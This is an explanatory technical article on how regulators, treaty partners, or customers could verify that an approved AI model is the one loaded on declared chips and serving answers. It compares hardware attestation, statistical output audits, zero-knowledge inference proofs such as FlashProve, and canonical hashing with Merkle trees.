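# Hardware attestation that a specific AI model is loaded on declared chips

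## What would it mean to prove that a model is loaded on a chip?

Hardware attestation is a computer security method in which a component inside a machine produces a signed statement about the machine's identity and state, which someone can check remotely. *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a computer without confirmation that the computer is in a good state. AI governance researchers have proposed using the same method to support the narrower claim that a particular AI model is in the memory of particular chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this "model fingerprint attestation" in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

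Suppose a regulator has approved a developer's model based on outside experts' tests for dangerous abilities. Some months later, an inspector arrives. The developer points to a pod, a group of AI chips linked closely enough to run one model together, and says it is running the approved model and nothing else. The inspector can read the serial numbers on the chips but cannot tell by looking at them which model is in their memory.

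In this case, the developer is the prover (the party that runs the chips and makes the claim), and the inspector is the verifier (the party that checks the claim). The chips in the pod are declared chips because the developer has reported their identity and location.

### Who wants such proof

States that sign an agreement on AI would be the most demanding verifiers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks to international security and judging them manageable. A state that keeps such a rule while its rival cheats may fall behind, so neither may be willing to sign unless each can check the other. Harack and colleagues point to the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible, eventually including the Intermediate-Range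 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

Regulators and auditors within one country have a similar need, usually against a less powerful adversary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists governments and external auditors among those who could gain a better view of what developers do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the verifier must be able to confirm a claim without direct access to the model's proprietary details, a condition developers would probably insist on. The prover can also be a public agency. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concerns an agency that uses a model to help judge grant applications, and an independent body that checks whether the agency ran the approved model with the approved instructions. Paying customers have a commercial reason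 to want proof, since a provider could save money by quietly serving a smaller model than it advertises.

All of these verifiers worry that after the experts test one model, the developer will run another, perhaps a later version with some of the safeguards trained away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" among the main difficulties when countries examine each other's models. They suggest showing that the code and weights in the evaluation are the same as those in training or deployment.

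An undeclared model is a different danger because no evaluator has seen it, and it runs on chips whose owner reports only the approved model. Baker and colleagues likewise divide verification into checking that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses include hidden data centres, where attestation does not help because a verifier cannot challenge chips that nobody has declared.

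### What the memory holds

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the chips combine with each input to compute an output. In memory, they are bytes like any other data. Suppose the inspector's pod holds a model with 400 billion weights at one byte each, or 400 gigabytes (GB). This size is realistic, since DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights (Saxena, Ju and colleagues, 2026, *BOOST*).

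No single chip in the pod can hold the 400 GB model. NVIDIA lists 141 GB of memory for its H200 accelerator, and NVIDIA's *DGX H200*, a server with eight of them, has 1,128 GB. Spread evenly, the model takes up 50 GB on each chip, leaving 91 GB free per chip and 728 GB across the pod, or almost two thirds of the memory. The free share would be larger on the same number of newer chips.

The developer can divide the model in two basic ways, which Mirzaei and Mitra (2026) describe in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*. Under tensor parallelism, each chip gets a slice of every layer, and the chips must combine their partial results twice per layer for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip gets a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. If an 80-layer model were split evenly across eight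 chips, the first chip would hold layers 1 to 10. Large deployments often mix the two methods. The inspector therefore won't find the whole model on any single chip, and what a given chip should hold depends on how the developer split the model.

Where on the chip the weights sit is less open to choice, and speed is the reason. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each step the chips have to read the weights again. The speed of the memory therefore sets the pace more than the speed of the arithmetic does, as Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain. This is why current accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks placed right beside the processor. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives a lower bound for the time per step when the chips serve few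 requests at once:

minimum step time = (batch size × cache size + size of the weights) / total memory bandwidth

The batch size is the number of requests the chips handle together, and the cache is the stored working data for the text so far in each request. An H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second. If all eight chips read their 50 GB at once, reading the weights alone takes about 10 milliseconds, which limits output to under 100 tokens per second for each request. If the weights were in the host computer's memory instead, each chip would have to read its 50 GB over a link that NVIDIA lists at 128 GB per second. That would take 0.4 seconds at best, nearly forty times as long.

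So a model that answers at full speed on such chips has all or nearly all of its weights in HBM. The difference matters to a strict inspector, because a small part of a model can be stored elsewhere without slowing it down. Saxena and colleagues used a machine with an unusually fast link to host memory, which delivers about 10% of the bandwidth of HBM. They put roughly one page of weights in host memory for every ten in HBM and had the chip read from both at once. Together with a similar arrangement for the cache, this made generation 4.3% faster than using HBM alone. Putting a larger share outside HBM slows generation down. Some hardware uses no HBM. Patrick, Smolcic and colleagues describe how Groq serves models from small, fast memory inside the processors, which takes thousands of chips.

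In normal operation, the free memory holds the cache, which grows with the length of each text and the number of users. *All About Transformer Inference* calculates that a single text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache for LLaMA 2-13B, a much smaller model. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to keep hundreds of gigabytes of memory beyond what the weights need, even though the same space could hold a second model.

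### One challenge and one reply

The inspector's check relies on a few standard tools, including the cryptographic hash, which turns any amount of data into a short value (256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard). Changing a single byte of the data changes the value, and the hash is designed to make it infeasible to find other data with the same value. The hash of a model's weights is the model's fingerprint. When hardware or trusted code hashes something it has loaded, engineers call the result a measurement.

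A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since. In attestation, the device holds the private key. In the setup O'Gara and colleagues describe, a dedicated security module creates the key pair and signs the measurements, and the verifier receives the public key in advance.

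The root of trust is the component and key that everything else relies on. According to *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, these parts must be secure by design, because nothing beneath them can catch their errors. The last tool is the nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier sends with the question so that the prover cannot replay an old answer.

With these in hand, an exchange about chip 3 of the pod could run as follows.

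1. At the time of the evaluation, the experts compute the fingerprint of each of the eight shares of the model and file them. Harack and colleagues propose a model registry for this purpose, a database that lists a model's fingerprint beside its maker, its evaluations and their results.
2. On the day of the inspection, the inspector's computer draws a nonce and sends it to the pod.
3. Trusted code hashes the 50 GB of weights on chip 3, which yields a measurement M. The security module joins M, the nonce and the time into one message, signs it with the chip's private key and returns it.
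4. The inspector's computer checks the signature with the public key of chip 3, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and compares M with the fingerprint on file.

The inspector then repeats the check on the other seven chips. If a signature fails, the answer came from another device or somebody changed it on the way. A wrong nonce suggests that somebody recorded an earlier answer and replayed it. If only M is wrong, the right chip answered in time, but its memory holds something other than the approved share.

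*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* sets out almost this procedure, with the signed report written as Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp), where ‖ means "joined to". The measurement, M, covers the weights, the software that runs the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. The agency publishes the approved hashes in a public log when it adopts its policy, so it cannot later redefine what counted as correct. The auditor never needs the weights themselves, which satisfies the condition about proprietary details.

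The IETF divides the checking between a "Verifier", which appraises the evidence, and a "Relying Party", which acts on the result. An inspector may well do both jobs. If the two are separate, the relying party can still create the nonce itself, an option that IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) describes. It then doesn't need to depend on anyone else to know that an answer is fresh.

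The harder difference from ordinary attestation is that the developer owns the chip and may want to cheat. The developer keeps the chip in its own building and controls its power and network. Software under the developer's control could copy the right fingerprint into its reply. The signature adds assurance only as long as the developer can't get the private key and the measurement code reports the true fingerprint.

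### Five claims in one

The developer told the inspector that the approved model is running on this pod and that nothing else is. That statement contains five claims, and most of them can be false even if the others are true.

*Identity* is the claim that the bytes in memory are the bytes that the experts tested. Harack and colleagues want rules that can apply "all the way down to each byte", and a hash check meets that standard because it fails if any byte changes. A harmless change, such as storing the same weights in a different number format, therefore fails the check just as swapping in a different model does.

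*Place* is the claim that the bytes are on this chip. The inspector learns from the reply which key signed it, but has to rely on the chip's maker and on physical checks to know that the key belongs to a chip in this rack and to no other device.

*Time* is the claim that the bytes are there now. The nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the measurement it signs may be old. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, the system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash for every later statement. If someone changes the memory in between, a fresh signature will still cover the old hash. *SILK* (2026) notes that when an accelerator's memory is open to tampering, a root of trust can authenticate a model as it loads, but this does not guarantee that the data are intact when the chip uses them. In the exchange above, the trusted code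 hashed the weights after the nonce arrived, which is slower but gives stronger evidence.

Identity, place and time together make up residency, which means that specific data is in a specific chip's memory at a specific time. In the rest of the sentence, the developer claims more than residency.

*Completeness* is the claim that nothing else is loaded. Eight correct replies account for 400 GB of memory but not the other 728 GB. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem in monitoring staff, where it is easy to give a verifier information but hard to prove that the information is complete. The developer faces the same burden here, because a correct answer about one part of the memory is no evidence about the rest.

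*Use* is the claim that this model produces the outputs people receive. A developer could keep the approved model loaded on all eight chips and pass every challenge, yet send its customers' requests to a different model in another building. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* covers use separately from loading. In its design, one signed statement identifies the loaded model and another identifies the inputs. A third, made for each answer, links the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives).

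## What can be shown without special hardware?

If the chips in the inspector's pod have no security module, or have one the inspector does not trust, the developer can still run ordinary software and send the inspector the results. The strength of this evidence depends on what a dishonest developer would need to fake it.

### Hashes from the developer's own software

The weakest evidence is a hash that the developer's own program reports. The inspector asks what is in the memory of chip 3, and a program on the host computer returns a 256-bit hash that matches the one on file. The program is supposed to compute the hash by reading 50 GB of memory, but the developer could have it return a stored copy instead. If the regulator publishes its model registry, anyone can look up the hash. A matching reply therefore shows only that someone knew the hash at some point.

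A signature made with a key that the developer controls shows only that the developer vouches for what was signed. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking commercial AI services, Song (2026) rejects signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Signing a nonce together with the stored fingerprint does not solve this problem.

To get anything from the nonce, the inspector has to put it into the hash itself. The inspector sends a random number n and asks for

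answer = H(n ‖ W)

where W is the 50 GB of weights and H is the hash function. Every n gives a different answer, so the developer cannot have stored the right one. The order matters here. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes and carries only a small internal state from one block to the next. If the inspector asked for H(W ‖ n) instead, the developer could hash the weights once, save that state, delete the weights and still finish the calculation for any nonce.

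The inspector also has to know the correct answer, preferably without holding a copy of the weights. During the evaluation, the experts could draw a thousand nonces, compute the answer to each and keep both lists secret. The inspector would then use each nonce and its answer only once.

A correct answer proves that some computer with access to the whole file did the calculation after the nonce arrived. That computer could have read the file from a disk anywhere while chip 3 held something else. Honest developers also keep a copy on disk, because the chips have to load the model from somewhere. A nonce alone sets no deadline, so timed memory tests add one that is meant to be too short for reading the file from disk.

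### Comparing answers with a reference model

The inspector could instead judge the model by its answers, as customers must when they can reach a model only through a provider's interface. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how much such a customer can learn. Their auditor sends prompts to the service and compares the replies with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. If the provider is honest, then for every prompt x and answer y

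P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

In words, the service gives each answer with the same probability as the reference copy. The auditor looks for evidence that this is false.

Crude substitutions are easy to detect from a model's text. Cai and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished text from different models about 98% of the time, and text from larger and smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. They then tried the same approach on quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and money. For four models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version. The classifiers distinguished the originals from the 8-bit versions with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

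Other simple checks did little better. When asked about themselves, models named their family and developer but gave their size or number format correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to pose as Llama usually made them claim to be Llama. Quantisation barely changed benchmark scores. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%.

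A more sensitive method is a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections of answers are:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the service, b and b′ are answers from the reference copy, E is the average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the two sources behave alike, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, and the sum is zero.

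A provider can defeat this test by cheating only some of the time. If it sends a share s of requests to the substitute, MMD² shrinks to s² times its value under full substitution, so cheating on 20% of requests reduces it to 4% of that value. Cai and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from 8-bit and full-precision versions of 70-billion-parameter Llama models. At 20% substitution, the test caught the mixture about 5% of the time, which was also the false alarm rate they had allowed. For smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the substitute.

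Honest providers can also fail these tests. An auditor could turn off the randomness in the model's choice of tokens and require the provider's text to match the auditor's own copy exactly. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own machines. They attribute the mismatches to small differences in how GPUs calculate and in the providers' software.

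The strongest software evidence in the study came from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token. Even quantisation changes them noticeably. But they also vary somewhat with the hardware and software, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. Four of the eleven providers the researchers surveyed in March 2025 did not release log probabilities. A provider that recognises an audit can also send the auditor's prompts to the real model and everyone else's to a cheaper substitute. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was both widely usable and reliable against a provider determined to cheat, and suggested TEEs as a way forward.

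More recent work has tried to address these weaknesses. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) deals with mixed routing, in which a relay (a service that resells access to other companies' models) sends some requests to the claimed model and others to a substitute. The auditor builds a statistical profile of the claimed model from a reference endpoint, then uses it to estimate which model is answering and what share of requests goes to a substitute. This is more useful than a pass or fail result when a provider substitutes models only part of the time. The paper's benchmark has 16 models from 10 families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The method still depends on a reference that the auditor trusts, and for a closed model the only one available may be the developer's own service.

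*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a provider that recognises audits. In its scheme, the customer hides three test tokens at random positions in an ordinary prompt and arranges the input so that the test tokens and the real ones cannot influence each other. The provider runs the model under a privacy method, such as computing on encrypted data, so it cannot see which tokens are the test. The three test tokens can be placed in a 100-token prompt in 176,851 ways. The customer then compares the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) at the test positions with values that a trusted party computed beforehand.

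This test detected very small changes to a model. Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between two sets of logits for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Running the same model again on a GPU changed the total by at most 10.9. One step of further training on a single text changed it by at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation changed it by at least 3,499. An inspector worried about a retrained model would want this sensitivity. However, the protocol assumes that the weights are public and needs a privacy method that adds considerable computation, so few developers of closed models could use it as it stands.

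### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI, the statement is that a particular set of secret weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. Such a proof would suit auditors. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running.

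The obstacle has been speed. Pal and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of language model inference as thousands of times slower than inference itself. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for much larger models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from the same problem as Cai and colleagues, that a user cannot reliably tell from the output which model is responding. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, like the model in the inspector's pod.

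1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. Like a fingerprint, a commitment is a short value tied to one exact set of weights, but its construction also lets later proofs refer to the weights without revealing them. This step takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
2. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer.
3. The provider's GPU goes through the prompt and answer again and produces a proof. The proof establishes that there are weights that match the commitment, and that the model with those weights produces this answer from this prompt.
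4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The customer does not need the weights.

The third step comes after the answer is written, so the prover can process all the positions together instead of one token at a time. Llama 4 Maverick also has a mixture-of-experts design, so each token passes through only part of the network. The prover therefore works with about 17 billion parameters per token instead of all 400 billion.

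FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 requests in a batch, and about 17 with a single request, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Both rates include prompt tokens. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method (not the Llama model of the same name), cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

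This is a large advance on earlier work. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving an answer still takes far more GPU time than generating it. In Anthropic's comparison with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as the inference, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at its heaviest load. To prove every answer from a busy pod of eight such chips, the developer would need between 576 and 752 more chips.

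A verifier could reduce the GPU time needed by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers, chosen after the developer has sent them. Proving 1% of the answers would add 72% to 94% to the GPU time. Even a small sample is a powerful test, because each valid proof shows that the declared model produced that answer. If a developer used a substitute model for 20% of answers and could not prove any of them, it would pass 50 random checks with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The MMD test did no better than chance at detecting substitution at the same 20% rate.

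*Maverick* has the customer's computer check the server's matrix multiplications as they happen, so the server doesn't have to generate a proof or do any other work beyond the inference. But a customer with a GPU stores part of the model and runs it locally, which the developer of a closed model would probably not allow.

### The limits of FlashProve

Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and the prototype is some way from everyday use. The prompt and answer together can have at most 1,024 tokens, which is too few for long documents or for models that reason at length before answering. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

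The security guarantee also depends on whether the software matches the mathematics. Claude helped build the system, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic does not promise that all three agree. The system has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but the fast one could still accept a forged proof that the slow one would reject.

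Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses integers, whereas chips normally run models in floating-point arithmetic and round the results as they go. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then has no valid proof to offer. For the inspector, this again concerns the identity claim, because the proof covers an integer version of the model and not the exact calculation that serves customers. Anthropic's own cost comparison has a similar mismatch, since FlashProve used 4-bit weights and vLLM ran an 8-bit version.

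Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, does not change the normal calculation. The provider records intermediate results while the model runs, commits to them, and afterwards proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The system is also at an early stage, and one of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

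### How the methods compare on the five claims

The table sets out how far each software method supports the five claims in the developer's statement.

| Method | Identity | Place | Time | Completeness | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint from the developer's software | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hash of a nonce and the weights | Yes, for a file the developer can read | No | The file was available after the nonce arrived | No | No |
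| Comparison of answers | Approximate, and weak against quantisation if only text is available | No | At the time of the test | No | Statistical, and only if the provider cannot recognise the test |
| FlashProve | Yes, for an integer version of the committed weights | No | The weights were available after the prompt arrived | No | Yes, for each answer with a proof |

A proof of inference can be stronger evidence than hardware attestation that a particular model was used. A valid proof shows that an answer was computed with specific weights, whether or not anyone trusts the chip. An attestation of what is in memory doesn't show that the model there produced the answer, and it is no more reliable than the chip maker's keys and firmware.

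A FlashProve proof does not show where the model is loaded. Song says that a FlashProve-Next proof is about possessing a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what", and the same is true of FlashProve. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take up about 200 GB, but FlashProve's prover runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory by keeping the weights in the host computer's memory and streaming them through the GPU a few layers at a time. A valid proof can therefore come from a chip that never held the whole model.

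Even if the inspector receives a valid proof for every answer the developer's customers get, the developer could be producing both the answers and the proofs in another building while the declared pod trains a model that nobody has evaluated. According to Razzaq, one of the uses Anthropic proposes is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. To confirm this, a regulator would also need to link each proof to a declared chip and account for the rest of the chip's time and memory.

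How much this matters depends on who is checking. Song points out that a provider who first answers with a cheap model and later runs the real one to obtain a proof saves nothing, because the second run costs at least as much as honest service. That will satisfy a customer worried about being overcharged, but a state that wants to hide a model from a treaty partner may be willing to pay for both runs.

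## How is a model turned into a fingerprint?

In the exchange with chip 3, the inspector compared the chip's measurement with a fingerprint that the experts had filed months earlier. The two match only if the experts and the chip hashed the same bytes in the same order. An honest developer can easily fail this test, because software rearranges a model's bytes between the file and the chip without changing what the model does.

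### The file, the shard and the memory layout

The easiest thing to hash is the file on disk. Many developers store weights in the safetensors format, which *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes in detail. The first 8 bytes of the file give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix), and the weights follow. A hash of the whole file covers the header too, so rewriting the header changes the hash even if every weight stays the same.

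A model also needs a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The signing format from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, lists the hash of each file and puts one signature over the list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. Sharif points out in a proposal to the IETF that such signatures protect stored files and don't cover a model's outputs. They don't cover the contents of a chip's memory either.

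The serving software has usually rearranged each chip's share of the model, or shard. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, write the contents of chip r as

P_r = L_r(W)

where W is the model in its standard file layout and L_r is the loader, the program that fills chip r. The loader may split, join, pad or transpose tensors, or convert their numbers to another format. The loader in vLLM, for instance, joins the query, key and value matrices of each attention layer, which the standard layout keeps apart.

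The tensors are also scattered across memory. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, explain that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, keeps each tensor in one unbroken stretch of memory but puts different tensors wherever there is room. A program that hashed chip 3's memory from the first address to the last would also hash the cache, which changes with every request. The program therefore needs a table showing where each tensor is, and the inspector has to trust the software that supplies the table.

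### Why one model has many hashes

| Change | Effect on the model's answers | Hash of the file | Hashes of the shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading the model over 16 chips instead of 8 | None, apart from rounding | Same | Different |
| Joining or transposing matrices during loading | None, apart from rounding | Same | Different |
| Reordering channels in the file | None, apart from rounding | Different | Different |
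| Quantising the file | Usually small | Different | Different |
| One more step of training | Usually small | Different | Different |

Channels are the separate numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the simplest case, two connected weight matrices W₁ and W₂ turn an input x into W₂ f(W₁x), where f acts on each channel separately. If P is a matrix that shuffles the channels, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(P W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

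A developer can reorder the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next to match, which changes the stored bytes but not the output. *ScaleBITS* (2026) uses this kind of reordering to group the channels that are most sensitive to quantisation. The chip does no extra work at run time because the developer can store the weights in their new order.

Quantisation causes more trouble, because two honest people who quantise the same model may not get the same bytes. *SHq* (2026), a paper on quantisation methods, repeated one 3-bit conversion of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. Running the same code on the same type of GPU gave identical results, even a week later. On a different type of GPU, 41% to 42% of the weights differed, although most of these versions strayed from the original model's predictions by amounts that differed by less than 2%.

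Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a format for running quantised models on ordinary computers, and could assess 198 of them. None recorded enough about the software and hardware used for the conversion for an outsider to repeat it from the record. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly after supplying two missing details. One was the quantisation recipe for each tensor, which only some of the models needed. The other was a compiler setting that controls whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding step.

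The inspector could avoid the problem by having the experts test and hash the 8-bit model that the developer will serve. If they test a 16-bit version instead, somebody they trust has to repeat the conversion to 8-bit and get the same bytes. This is feasible if the developer fixes the settings in advance. Liu and Tsai found one compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and worsened the model's text prediction by only 0.06%.

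Liu and Tsai's results are a good reason not to accept small differences between the expected and the actual weights. In their tests, someone could make the smallest possible change to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes standing out from the ordinary differences between computers. In a model with 400 billion weights, that is 800 million weights. A targeted edit to the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) also escaped their statistical tests.

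### Agreeing on a canonical format

A canonical format is a fixed rule for turning a model into bytes, so that everyone who follows it gets the same hash. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural network computations, sorts the tensors by name and records each one's raw bytes, number format, shape and stride (the spacing of its entries in memory). Ali and Cassioli also sort by name, and hash each tensor in two steps:

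tensor hash = H("tensor:" ‖ name ‖ number format ‖ shape ‖ H(bytes))

Details such as a matrix's shape matter because the same 256 bytes could be an 8-by-8 matrix or a 4-by-16 one. For a pod, the rule should also fix the order of bytes within each number, the contents of any padding and how to divide the model between chips. It must name the hash procedure too, since hashing a file from start to finish gives a different value from hashing it in blocks and combining the results.

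The trusted code on the pod could put the weights back into canonical order before hashing them. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) does something similar to find which weights changed between two versions of a model. Its converter gathers the slices of each tensor, separates joined matrices, undoes any reordering and restores the standard names. But no converter can recover digits that the loader rounded away, and the chips would have to exchange slices during the inspection.

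Alternatively, the experts could work out in advance what each chip should hold. *FlashBoot* (2026), a system for loading models quickly, already loads a model once with the exact settings for serving and saves each chip's weights in the byte order they have in GPU memory. The experts could run this step themselves on the weights they tested, then hash the eight resulting files. The code on the chip would then do very little, so an inspector could examine it more easily. However, the experts would need a new set of hashes whenever the developer changed the number of chips or the layout.

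### A tree over eight shards

With eight separate hashes, the registry needs eight entries for one model. A Merkle tree reduces them to a single value while still allowing a check of each shard. Write L1 to L8 for the hashes of the shards on chips 1 to 8, and build the tree by hashing neighbours together:

- A = H(L1 ‖ L2), B = H(L3 ‖ L4), C = H(L5 ‖ L6), D = H(L7 ‖ L8)
- E = H(A ‖ B), F = H(C ‖ D)
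- R = H(E ‖ F)

The root, R, is the fingerprint of the whole model. Changing any byte on any chip changes that chip's hash and every value above it, including R.

To check chip 3 alone, the inspector needs its measured hash L3 and three others: L4, A and F. The inspector computes B from L3 and L4, E from A and B, and R from E and F, then compares R with the registry. The developer can supply the three extra hashes, which total 96 bytes, because finding false values that still lead to R would require breaking the hash function. The calculation also fixes the shard's position, so the developer cannot pass off shard 5 as shard 3. For 1,024 shards, the inspector would need only ten extra hashes.

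Ali and Cassioli also put a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" in front of the data before each hash, a step the formulas above omit for brevity. Without labels, someone could present the 64 bytes of L1 ‖ L2 as model data and get the valid hash A.

Suppose the developer retrains layer 25 of an 80-layer model in which each layer takes up about 5 GB. Under pipeline parallelism, chip 3 holds layers 21 to 30, so only L3, B, E and R change. If L3 is the root of a smaller tree with one branch per layer, the developer needs to rehash only the 5 GB of layer 25 and a few short values above it. Under tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of layer 25, so all eight shard hashes and every value above them change, though the developer still rehashes 5 GB in total.

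The developer and the registry can use this shortcut, but an inspector cannot, because reusing old hashes for the other 79 layers would assume that those layers are unchanged, which is what the inspection is supposed to verify. Trusted code therefore has to read all 400 GB again during the inspection.

A tree also helps locate the difference when a check fails, whereas a single hash shows only that something differs. Ali and Cassioli altered one byte at a time in small synthetic models, and their tree identified the altered tensor every time. If only one tensor in the pod differs, the inspector might suspect a deliberate edit or a memory fault, while a different number format or model is more likely if every tensor differs. To make this comparison, the inspector needs the expected hash of each tensor or an authentic copy of the model.

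### Adapters need their own entry

Developers often customise a model by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the common LoRA method, the chip uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 16,384 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W.

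The pod can keep an adapter's matrices, B and A, in its free memory, so all eight shards still match the registry while the adapter is in use. The root R therefore covers only the base model, although even a small adapter can change how the model behaves. If the developer instead permanently adds the product BA to the weight matrix W, the bytes of W change and the check fails.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that a check should cover the base model and the adapter and preserve a cryptographic link between them. The registry could link them with an entry such as H("adapter" ‖ R ‖ R_a), where R_a is the root of a tree over the adapter's weights. The entry would approve that adapter only with that base model. A developer serving one base model with 50 adapters would need 50 entries, and the inspector would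 have to know which adapters are in memory.

### How long hashing takes

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs estimate that an ordinary processor needs "several minutes" to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100 GB model. In the same paper, they also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Hashing the pod's 400 GB on one processor could therefore take from about two minutes to 15 minutes or more.

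The paper instead proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, where they already are. Unlike the steps of one long SHA-256 calculation, the branches of a Merkle tree do not depend on each other, so thousands of GPU threads can hash different blocks at once. According to the paper, this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds and takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The paper gives no measurements for either figure, and its "Performance Results" section is empty.

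Gan and Ghodsi measured the speed of such a system on much smaller models. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Their fastest method on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The speedup was greatest with SHA-3 and smaller with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions. Four types of GPU produced identical hashes, as a registry would require.

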